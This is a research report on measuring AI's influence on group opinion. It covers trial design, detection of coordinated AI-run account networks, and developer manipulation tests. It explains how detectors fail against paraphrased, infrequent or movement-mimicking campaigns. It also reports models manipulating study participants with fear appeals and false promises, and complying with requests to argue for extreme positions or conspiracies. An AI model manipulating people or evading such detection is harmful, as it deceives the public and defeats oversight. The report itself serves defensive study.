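To measure how AI affects a group, researchers could give a system to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. But people in the same town read the same local news and often work for the same employers, so 1,000 people from one town provide less information than 1,000 from all over the country.

The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of people a study needs:

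design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

Here k is the number of people surveyed in each community. r measures how alike a community's members are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all give the same answer.

With 1,000 people per community and an r of 0.01, the design effect is 10.99. The study of a 1-point effect now needs 40,000 × 10.99, or about 440,000, people per arm. That is 440 communities per arm, or 880 in total.

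If half the public supports the policy, even an r of 0.01 means that support in a typical community is about five points above or below 50%. A one-point effect is hard to find among towns that already differ by that much.

Surveying more people in each town helps only up to a point:

| People surveyed in each community | Communities per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,360 | 43,600 |
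| 100 | 796 | 79,600 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 439,600 |
| 10,000 | 404 | 4,039,600 |

The number of communities never falls below 400, because extra answers measure each town more precisely but don't make the towns more alike.

Researchers need far fewer towns if they survey each one before and after and compare the changes in support, which probably vary less between towns than support itself. If the changes have a standard deviation of two points, Lehr's rule gives 16 × 2² / 1², or 64 towns per arm, to detect a 1-point effect. Larger effects are also much easier to detect. A 5-point effect needs only about 18 towns of 1,000 people in each arm, even without the earlier survey.

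### What goes wrong when people talk to one another

Comparing AI users with non-users in the same town would be far cheaper, but it can give the wrong answer however many people take part.

In a hypothetical town, half the residents use an AI assistant, and support for a policy starts at 50% in both groups. The assistant directly raises support among its users by two points. Users also talk to their neighbours, and these conversations raise everyone's support by three points. Support ends up at 55% among users and 53% among non-users.

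| Comparison | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Users with non-users in the same town | 2 points |
| Users with people in a similar town without AI | 5 points |
| Non-users with people in a similar town without AI | 3 points |
| The whole town with a similar town without AI | 4 points |

Comparing users with non-users in the town misses the three points that came through conversation, because the non-users have moved too. Choosing the users at random wouldn't solve this, and a larger sample would only measure the two-point difference between the groups more precisely.

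The error can be worse if people react against what they hear. If the conversations annoyed everyone and lowered support by three points, users would end at 49% and non-users at 47%. The comparison would still suggest that AI had raised support by two points, although support had fallen in both groups.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, similarly distinguishes the effect of a small-scale change from that of a large-scale one. In most experiments on social media and mental health, a few people quit while nearly everyone around them keeps using it. Felton compares this to one person giving up smoking in a cramped building full of heavy smokers. That person still breathes other people's smoke, so an experiment would show less benefit than if the whole building had quit.

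Some of this influence doesn't pass through friends. Felton points out that news outlets may publish more negative stories if people share those more on social media, which affects readers who have never had an account. Similarly, someone who avoids AI assistants may still read articles that other people wrote with them.

Experiments on social media feeds have this problem too. In one of Meta's experiments with outside researchers, some users saw posts in chronological order rather than in an order chosen by the company's algorithm. But their friends still had the algorithmic feed and shared posts from it, so the algorithm still affected what both groups saw. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that effects close to zero in such experiments may be partly due to this mixing. *Monte Carlo Experiments of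 Network Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) reports a similar error in simulated networks, where encouraging some users to post more also led others to post more, which made the encouragement seem less effective than it was.

### An experiment with Indonesian households

Princeton University and the Indonesian polling company SMRC tested whether quitting social media has a different effect when other people in the household quit too. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they studied 1,502 regular social media users in 30 provincial capitals. They randomly asked 399 people to quit for a month on their own, and 701 to quit with any other willing adults in their household. The remaining 402 carried on as usual.

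SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports how people's scores, all on a scale from 0 to 100, changed compared with the scores of those who carried on.

| Measure | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing | Up 0.8 | Up 1.6 |
| Positive mood | Up 0.4 | Up 1.6 |
| Sleep quality | Up 2.5 | Up 3.9 |
| Anxiety | Down 2.1 | Down 2.6 |
| Depression | Down 2.1 | Down 1.4 |

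Quitting together had a larger effect on every measure except depression. This fits the idea that other people's habits matter. SMRC concluded that quitting together brings wider benefits, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The effect on overall wellbeing was statistically significant only for people who quit with their household, but that group was also much larger, so an effect of the same size was more likely to reach significance. SMRC reports no direct test of the difference between the two groups.

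According to Felton, only about a third of the other household members followed the instruction to quit. Even households that quit completely still had friends and colleagues on social media, so the experiment may understate the effect of a whole community quitting.

Felton suggests that trials of whole communities could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. Researchers could copy the Indonesian design by offering an AI assistant to one person in some households and to everyone in others, then asking about their political opinions. But they would first have to find enough people who weren't already using an assistant.

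### When everyone uses the same assistant

In the example of the imaginary town, a similar town without AI showed what would have happened otherwise. Once nearly everyone uses the same assistant, there is no such town to compare with. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that social media is now so common that researchers can hardly find non-users who represent the general population. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, warn that as the number of non-users falls, it will become harder to study AI's effects by introducing it to new users.

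People who still avoid AI may differ from users in other ways, such as being older or more suspicious of technology companies, and they may hear an assistant's arguments from friends anyway. Comparing this year's opinions with last year's mixes the effect of AI with everything else that happened in between.

Comparing people who use different assistants isn't much better. If one assistant moves its users five points and another moves its users four in the same direction, the measured difference is only one point. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested edited political posts with similar biases, so the comparison could hide much of the effect.

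Researchers can instead take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Its members also reported meeting more people in person, and some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

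This was still a small-scale change, because everyone else could keep using AI. The experiment also affected relatives who got calls about recipes, but they weren't in the study. If a whole town gave up AI, some people might enjoy the extra calls and others might tire of them.

The study was also small for the effect it found. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A single comparison would need about 1,600 people per arm to reliably detect an effect of 0.1, and they had just over 300. Surveying people several times helped, but 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts statistically, but this works only if they had good enough information about the people who left.

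Taking AI away may also not undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who have used the language-learning app Duolingo for years. If they stop for a week, they will still remember most of what they learned, but this doesn't mean the app taught them nothing.

A 2026 experiment on X suggests that a feed algorithm can have a lasting effect on political opinions. Switching from a chronological feed to X's algorithm had an effect on people's opinions, but switching the other way did not. If AI assistants also change opinions in ways that last, an experiment that takes the assistants away could find no effect even if they had already shifted the whole population's opinions.

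### Ways to recover a comparison

Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning people who know one another to the same arm of a study. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) proves that this reduces the error under certain conditions, and finds large improvements in simulations. But few communities are completely separate. Suppose half the towns in a study have the assistant and a fifth of everyone's conversations are with people from other towns. If influence spreads in proportion to those conversations, the difference between towns with and without the assistant falls from 4 points to 3.4.

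A planned British experiment shows how large such a study can become. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) describes a six-week trial of limits on social media for pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford. The trial will randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups, with a target of 4,500 pupils. If r were 0.01, a trial of that size could reliably detect a difference of six to seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Each school will have year groups in both arms, which makes the arms more alike, but pupils may have friends or siblings in the other arm. The researchers hope to finish their analysis by mid-summer 2027, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

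Researchers can learn how much influence passes through conversation by varying the share of people who receive the assistant. They might offer it to nobody in some towns, a quarter of residents in others and half in the rest. Support among non-users might then rise by 1.5 points where a quarter were offered it and by 3 points where half were. The gap between users and non-users could be two points in both cases, so measuring only that gap would miss the rise among non-users.

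This design needs more towns because it divides them among more arms. Researchers also can't safely use it to predict what happens at untested shares. In the naming game, a committed minority of about 20% had almost no effect, while one of 25% won over most of the group, so a study that stopped at 20% would have missed the most important result.

*Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) proposes a related method, in which researchers randomise individuals in one part of a network and whole clusters in another. Randomising individuals gives an estimate of the direct effect, and randomising clusters gives one that also includes part of the spillover. Researchers can combine the two to estimate the total effect of treating everyone.

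If a product launches in some places before others, the places still waiting can serve as a temporary control group. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, and researchers later used the different dates to study its effect on students' mental health. If an AI assistant launched the same way, and support for a policy rose by four points at colleges that had it and by one point at those still waiting, the estimated effect would be three points. This assumes that support would otherwise have changed equally at both, which may be wrong if the company chose wealthier colleges first. The comparison also ends when the last college joins, so it can't measure effects that take longer to appear. If a company releases an assistant to a whole country on the same day, there is no control group within that country.

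The company can create a control group, called a holdout, by keeping a new feature from some of its users. For example, it could leave 2% of users without an AI editing tool for a year and compare their posts with everyone else's. If it chose these users individually, they would still read and respond to their friends' edited posts, so the comparison would miss most of the spillover. Withholding the tool from whole regions or groups of friends would work better, as long as those people didn't use a rival's tool. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies already run experiments on connected groups of users to improve their products. But when companies and academics have jointly studied effects on society, they have randomised individuals.

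Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can detect a change in opinion without a control group. If 5.5% of people switch from no to yes and 4.5% switch the other way, support rises by one percentage point. Detecting this takes about 7,800 people who answer twice, compared with 40,000 people in each of two separate surveys. But some people drop out, and answering the same questions repeatedly may change how the others think. Even if a panel detects a change, it may not show that AI caused it.

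### When a group's shift is easier to see

A shift can also be easier to detect in a group than in any one of its members. Suppose a woman rates her support for immigration every day on a scale from 0 to 100, and her answers typically vary by eight points for no lasting reason. By Lehr's rule, she would need to record 256 answers before and 256 after encountering an AI system to detect a lasting shift of two points. But if 10,000 people vary in the same way, independently of one another, their average varies by only 0.08 points, so one survey before and one after would clearly show a two-point shift.

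Surveying more people averages out only changes that differ from person to person. A terrorist attack or a recession may move everyone in the same direction at once, and a larger sample doesn't remove that shift.

Some group-level outcomes can be measured without a survey. An election count includes every valid vote, and a platform can count every public post on a topic. The stories about Zelenskyy's supposed yacht stood out in post counts, but a slight rise in worry about immigration would be harder to see, because the number of posts on that topic already rises and falls with the news.

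Even an obvious change can remain unexplained for years. Depression, self-harm and suicide have increased among American teenagers since about 2012. Researchers still disagree about how much of this social media caused, and Felton notes that economic troubles may also have contributed. An experiment can estimate how social media affects the participants, but explaining a past trend also requires working out what would have happened without social media.

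A group's shift is easiest to see when it is sudden and large, especially if it appears in counts of the whole group that were steady beforehand. Its cause is easier to find if the AI system reached some communities before other, similar ones. The hardest case is a slow drift of one or two percentage points in a country where nearly everyone uses similar assistants. A large panel could detect that drift, but there would be no comparison group to show what opinion would have been without AI.

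## How coordinated AI accounts are found, and where the methods fail

Investigators may be able to find the accounts behind a campaign even if nobody can measure how far it has moved public opinion. Platforms and researchers look for what they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The definition doesn't depend on whether the posts are true, whether AI wrote them or whether anyone believed them.

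Finding coordinated AI accounts depends largely on luck. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reported that most researchers discover these networks by running into bots online or getting a tip. Clemson University's *digital yard signs* describes an AI-run network of at least 686 accounts that tried to influence the 2024 American election and published over 130,000 posts. The researchers found no sign that the platform had suspended any earlier accounts in the network. More systematic methods examine a single post, a single account, or the similarities between accounts.

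### Judging one post or one account

Software that detects AI-written text needs enough text to work with. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used a commercial detector called Pangram, which works best on texts of more than 100 words written in complete sentences. Another popular detector, GPTZero, checks only texts of at least 250 characters, and most tweets are much shorter, as *DACTYL* (2025) points out.

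Correctly identifying a post as AI-written doesn't show that the account is fake, because many real people publish text that an assistant wrote for them. Operators' mistakes sometimes reveal more. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) tries to reconstruct how one campaign produced its texts, partly from instructions to the AI that were accidentally left in them.

An account offers more evidence than a post, including its profile, contacts and posting frequency. Botometer, a well-known bot detector, uses more than 1,000 such features. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) used only 20, all describing how much an account's behaviour changes. It represented each account's history as a string of symbols for posts, reposts, replies and pauses, cut the string into segments, and measured how much the segments differed. Genuine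 users' behaviour changed moderately. Some bots barely changed, while others changed abruptly, possibly because their owners had given them a new purpose.

The researchers tested both methods on about 32,000 bots and 43,000 people. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that the method flags, and has a maximum of 1. Botometer scored 0.92 and the simpler method 0.86.

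But a campaign can consist of accounts that each look normal. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an account that changes its name. Many people do this, but it is hard to explain innocently why a group of accounts would keep passing the same names around. Pacheco and colleagues also ran a bot detector on the coordinated accounts they had found in three investigations. In two of them, most of the accounts looked human.

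### Finding accounts that are too similar

Pacheco and colleagues assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. Their method has four steps.

An investigator first chooses a trace, a recorded behaviour that a campaign's accounts might share. Researchers studying the 2019 Hong Kong protests chose pictures, and ignored accounts with fewer than five picture posts because they offered too little evidence.

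The second step is to compare every pair of accounts. One measure of similarity divides the number of pictures that both accounts posted by the number of different pictures they posted in total. If two accounts each posted ten pictures and five were the same, they posted 15 different pictures in total, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

In the third step, the investigator keeps only the links that chance is unlikely to explain. Suppose 1,000 accounts each choose ten pictures at random from a collection of 1,000. Of the 499,500 pairs of accounts, about 1,900 will share exactly two pictures by chance, but there is only about a 0.4% chance that even one pair will share five. Five shared pictures are therefore good evidence of coordination, while two are not. The calculation is harder in practice because some pictures are more popular than others. Pacheco and colleagues simply kept the strongest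 1% of links.

Finally, the investigator groups accounts that are linked to one another, directly or through other accounts, and reads their posts. In Hong Kong this produced three clusters totaling 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them.

The same steps work with other traces:

| Trace | Subject | What Pacheco and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | Accounts that people had submitted to a bot detector | 7,879 accounts that shared names, including six that used both pro-Trump and anti-Trump names and apparently sought money from both sides |
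| Order of hashtags | The 2018 American midterms | 1,809 accounts, including hundreds that posted through the same gun-control app |
| Reposts | The White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria | One cluster that supported the group and one that attacked it |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrencies | Accounts that seemed to be inflating the price of particular coins, along with a lot of ordinary spam |

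With this method, a larger campaign gives investigators more pairs of accounts to compare. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. An operator who needs many accounts to create a false majority therefore also creates many more links for investigators to find.

### What language models change

Older networks often posted the same text from every account, which made them easy to catch. A language model can phrase one message in many ways, so searching for repeated wording finds much less. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw this in 2020, when the best-known language model was GPT-2, so they looked at hashtags. Accounts with the same target are likely to share hashtags even if their sentences differ.

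Other signals don't depend on wording either. Accounts may post at the same times, attack the same people, repost one another or have suspiciously similar histories. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested some of these signals on 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, some of which promoted cryptocurrency scams. A method that compared reposts and another that compared posting times each scored 0.99, so AI writing did little to hide that network.

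The same methods did worse on 32 influence campaigns that Twitter had identified. Comparing posting times scored 0.76 on average. Comparing reposts averaged 0.53, but scored zero on nine campaigns and at least 0.95 on four. Measuring changes in behaviour scored 0.88. A platform that relied on one trace would catch some campaigns almost completely and miss others altogether.

Investigators of real campaigns rarely know every account involved, so they can't be sure what a method missed. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoided this problem by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data from Telegram, a messaging service on which channels broadcast to subscribers. The data contained 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels and covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran from March to August 2025. Each campaign added 5, 10 or 20 channels, and a language model wrote their posts.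 Most of the posts were ordinary comments on the news, and the rest promoted a fictional claim.

The researchers scored each detector by how reliably it rated campaign channels as more suspicious than ordinary ones. A score of 1 means it always did so, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Searching for identical text scored 1 when the channels copied one another, but between 0.36 and 0.53 when each used its own wording. Searching for simultaneous posts scored at least 0.95 on synchronised campaigns and roughly 0.5 on the rest.

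Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. Software can represent each post as a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian. A detector that compared these numbers scored 1 on every campaign whose channels promoted the claim four times a day.

It struggled with quieter campaigns, in which each channel promoted a vague claim once a day. It scored 0.87 and 0.94 on these. Even a score of 0.94 means that about 6% of ordinary channels, or about 12 of the 195, look more suspicious than the average campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

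In He and colleagues' simulated debates, though, the AI agents lost almost all their effect when they posted rarely. If real people respond in the same way, an operator who wants to create a false majority can't easily post rarely and still influence people. Nobody has tested whether a campaign could make up for posting rarely by continuing for years.

The campaigns in *TeleTwin* may also have been harder to find than most real ones. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found remarkably similar patterns across several continents in campaigns that pose as grassroots movements. It suggests that the patterns arise because the people who run the accounts don't care about the cause, so they put little effort into making each account distinctive. This explanation may apply less to AI agents, which don't need to care about a cause to maintain a detailed personality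 for every account. They would still have to promote a common message, which the comparison of meanings detects.

### Adding up weak evidence

A detector too unreliable to judge a single post can still reveal a change across thousands. Suppose it flags 70% of AI-written posts and 10% of human ones. If people wrote all 10,000 posts on a topic, it will flag about 1,000, and chance will usually move that number by about 30. If AI wrote 500 of the posts, it will flag about 1,300, far more than chance would explain. But only about 350 of those 1,300 posts are AI-written, so nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong.

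*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) uses this idea to look for small AI-driven campaigns. The study placed GPT-written messages in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. One based on the language model RoBERTa performed best. Combining the detector's results by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns, which classifying each message separately could have missed. An earlier study, *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023), had found that unreliable classifiers could reveal a campaign only if it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

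Grimme found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in real posts about the 2024 American presidential election. The increase in AI-generated content is weak evidence of a campaign, since ordinary people were also using AI more. A burst of AI-written posts on one topic, from accounts that rarely wrote that way before, would be more suspicious.

### Why most alarms can be false

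Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their method for finding campaigns on equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but campaign accounts are probably a small minority on a real platform. Their average results on the 32 campaigns imply that the method catches about 88% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags about 11% of ordinary ones. The table applies these rates to a platform with a million accounts.

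| Share of accounts in a campaign | Campaign accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are in a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 440,000 | 55,000 | 89% |
| 1% | 8,800 | 108,900 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 880 | 109,890 | Under 1% |

The method is equally accurate in every row, but its alarms become less reliable because there are more ordinary accounts to flag by mistake. If campaigns controlled 1% of accounts, suspending every flagged account would silence more than 12 real users for each fake one. For 90% of the alarms to be correct at that share, the method could wrongly flag only about one ordinary account in 1,000.

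A platform can use such a method to choose which accounts to examine more closely, but that examination takes time. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say attackers have the advantage because they can vary their content with little effort, while defenders must spend resources on checking and lose users' trust when they make mistakes.

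These mistakes may affect some groups more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, it also flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels, including 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector based on similar wording had a different bias. During the war between Israel and Iran, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the Israeli percentages are rough. The detectors seem to have flagged channels for repeating the same sources rather than for holding a particular opinion, but a platform that acted on the results would still have punished some political communities more than others.

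### Why activists look coordinated

Looking for suspicious links among many accounts reduces false alarms if ordinary people act independently, but people in a political movement deliberately coordinate. Suppose a climate group asks 300 members to post at noon with the same hashtag, and gives them a sample message and a picture. Their posts will match in text, hashtag, picture and time, and may look more coordinated than those from a careful network of AI accounts.

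Pacheco and colleagues came across a gun-control app that posted automatically to President Trump, on behalf of its users, whenever somebody died from gun violence. Their method correctly identified the posts as coordinated, but the researchers stress that it can't show whether coordination is malicious or benign, or whether the accounts are authentic.

To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know who controls the accounts. Evidence that one person runs all 300 would settle the question, or a public appeal from the climate group explaining why its members posted together. The Weizenbaum Institute warns that a campaign may also join an existing movement as camouflage. A cluster could then contain 50 fake accounts and 250 sincere people, and a single verdict on the whole cluster would be wrong about one group or the other.

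A successful campaign makes the problem worse, because the people it persuades start posting similar messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of Telegram in which language models ran the channels. In each run of one campaign, 15 ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's claim in their own words, and the detector flagged 11 of them. The detector also flagged about half of all the ordinary channels, so this is weaker evidence than the 11 flags alone would suggest.

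### Watching for coordination all the time

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms and regulators require detectors that continuously scan live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination, with public audits of the results. The detectors would look at behaviour rather than opinions, so nobody would have to decide which posts are true. They want to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but don't expect to stop every one.

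They also see obstacles to detection. Fake accounts can increase a platform's revenue by inflating its activity figures, so platforms may not look hard for them. If the law required platforms to look, governments could abuse it by punishing platforms selectively. Operators could also train AI agents to imitate the bursts of activity that real movements produce.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, since defenders can't see how a real one makes its decisions. The results from *TeleTwin* are a reason not to rely on this. Every detector failed inside the simulated Telegram, including the one that compared meanings, which scored about 0.6. The simulated campaign channels diluted the signal by publishing more ordinary posts than those in the earlier test, but the detectors seem to have failed mainly because the ordinary channels were so alike. By the detector's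 measure, they resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real channels did. A platform that tuned its detector in such a simulation might be tuning it to conditions unlike those on the real platform.

The simulation may match future discussions better than current ones. If millions of people let the same few assistants write their posts, real discussions will also become more uniform, which will make a campaign harder to detect even if its operator becomes no more skilful.

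Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions that would share evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. It would combine technical signals with journalism and information from whistleblowers. This could reduce false alarms, because two independent kinds of evidence are much less likely to both be wrong about an account than one kind alone. It could also uncover campaigns spread too thinly across several platforms for any one of them to become suspicious. But the observatory could do little without data, most of which the platforms hold.

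### Who is in a position to see

Whether influence on a group is harder to detect than influence on individuals depends on who is looking. The table compares what four observers can normally see.

| | Ordinary user | Outside researcher | Social media platform | Company running the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private persuasion by an assistant | Their own conversation | Nothing, unless users share their conversations | Nothing, unless it also runs the assistant | Everybody's conversations |
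| Campaign by AI accounts | A few posts at a time | Public posts and profiles | Public posts and private activity logs | The operator's requests, if the operator uses its service |
| Unplanned bias in a popular assistant | A few answers | Answers to its own test questions | Posts by real people | Answers to all users |

Persuading people privately leaves no public evidence. The company that runs the model is best placed to detect it, but if that company is doing the persuading, it also has the most reason to hide it.

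People can't follow a majority they don't see, so a campaign that tries to create a false one has to be visible, and outsiders can look for it. European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments that people and bots had left on their Instagram and Facebook pages over 12 months. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found systematic manipulation by political campaigns and commercial spammers, and more coordinated activity about Iran than about any other topic.

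*Social diffusion sources can escape detection* points out that an account may be able to hide its role in spreading something from the public, but not from administrators with access to the platform's activity logs. If the account's operator runs an open-source model on their own computers, no AI company can see the requests, but the posts are still public and the platform still has its logs.

Finding the accounts is also easier than finding their owner. In *KI-Agenten betreiben offenbar autonome Netzwerke falscher Social-Accounts*, Wannenmacher (2026) notes that it is still partly unclear who was behind the agent-run campaigns that *The New York Times* exposed in September 2026. Investigators can remove a network without knowing who paid for it, but the same operator may then build another.

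If the influence comes from unplanned bias in a popular assistant, a search for coordination would miss it. If the assistant makes its users' posts more alike, the search could also wrongly flag thousands of real, unconnected people as a campaign.

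## What developers and regulators test, and what group-level monitoring would need

A company that runs an AI model can test it before release and look for misuse once people are using it. Published tests of influence mostly measure what happens when one person talks with one model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has described its tests in enough detail to show what they leave out.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

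*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which the company published in March 2026, reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers define manipulation as harmful persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of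 their payment.

The researchers measured Gemini's tactics separately from its success. In the policy experiments, another AI model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one tactic turned up in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The researchers detected no difference between the two versions' effects on participants' opinions or actions. On most measures, both had more effect than the cards.

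Some tactics may even have been counterproductive. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Still, a company can't judge how much influence a model has by counting its manipulative tactics.

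Results from one setting were also a poor guide to results in another. Gemini had the most influence on investments and the least on supplements, where one version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test in a private chat may therefore not predict what happens when ten AI accounts join a discussion.

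The researchers acknowledge that their work "only partially addresses" concerns about the manipulation of groups or society. They did not test the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. Even the pressure to conform came from a single chatbot in a private conversation, which is quite different from a forum where most of the accounts seem to agree.

### The threshold in Google's safety framework

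Google uses tests like these to decide whether a model needs extra precautions. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing. In September, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and if severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

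The word "substantially" is a poor fit for group influence. Suppose one model moves each user's opinion by 10 points, but only 1% of the population uses it. If users don't influence anyone else, the average opinion moves by 0.1 points. A second model moves each user's opinion by only one point in the same direction, but 60% of the population uses it, so the average moves by 0.6 points. A test on individuals would pick out the first model, although the second moves the average six times as far.

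The phrase "interactions with the model" is also narrow. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), Helen King of Google DeepMind says the level covers "direct human-AI interactions". Someone who reads a friend's AI-edited post, or sees an opinion with a thousand likes from AI accounts, has not interacted with a model in this sense.

Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might undermine human control. It set none for manipulation, where a lower threshold might have covered a small shift across a large population.

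When explaining how well companies should protect a manipulative model from theft, Google argues that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. That is a reasonable argument against very costly security. But people can defend themselves only if they notice the influence, and a slow drift in public opinion is especially hard to notice.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. It lists damage to groups and to democracy among the possible harms, but the main test measured the beliefs and behaviour of 610 individuals. Gemini 3 Pro influenced participants more than printed arguments did on most measures, but not detectably more than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the threshold.

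Of the 610 participants, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and 189 saw the printed arguments. Even if all 421 talked with the same model, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more on an evenly split yes-or-no question. That may be enough to detect a very strong ability to manipulate people, but not an effect of a few points.

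Google still assesses manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of about 14 pages on it, including tests by outside organisations. In March, King named audio, video, images, AI agents and conversations about deeply held beliefs as the next subjects for research. She did not mention groups, but research on agents could extend to them, since an agent can take part in a discussion among several people.

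### What other developers test

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers in its *Preparedness Framework*, the document it uses to prepare for severe risks. In version 2 (2025), it tracks only biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

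OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it entirely unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing rules for models.

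OpenAI's argument has some merit, because an AI company can't see how a post spreads on another company's platform, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that malicious activity rarely stays on one platform. But some causes of group influence are properties of the model, such as a bias in how it edits political posts. The developer is in the best position to find these before release.

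OpenAI has since added persuasion back to its published risks, listing it in its *Frontier Governance Framework* as harmful manipulation. The framework defines this to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This definition covers groups much better than Google's threshold does, but a company could adopt it and still test only one user at a time.

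xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, next to those for weapons and cyberattacks. In 2024 Anthropic published a test of persuasiveness that compared people's agreement with a claim before and after they read an argument for it. Governments have concentrated on individuals too. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters, and those measured separate conversations.

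A different kind of test measures whether a model will agree to manipulate people at all. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, created one in 2025 called the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with newer models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never tried to persuade anyone of extreme positions, such as support for terrorism or child abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, even when the testers used no tricks to get around its safeguards.

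Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found large differences between models. Several argued for conspiracy theories when asked, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

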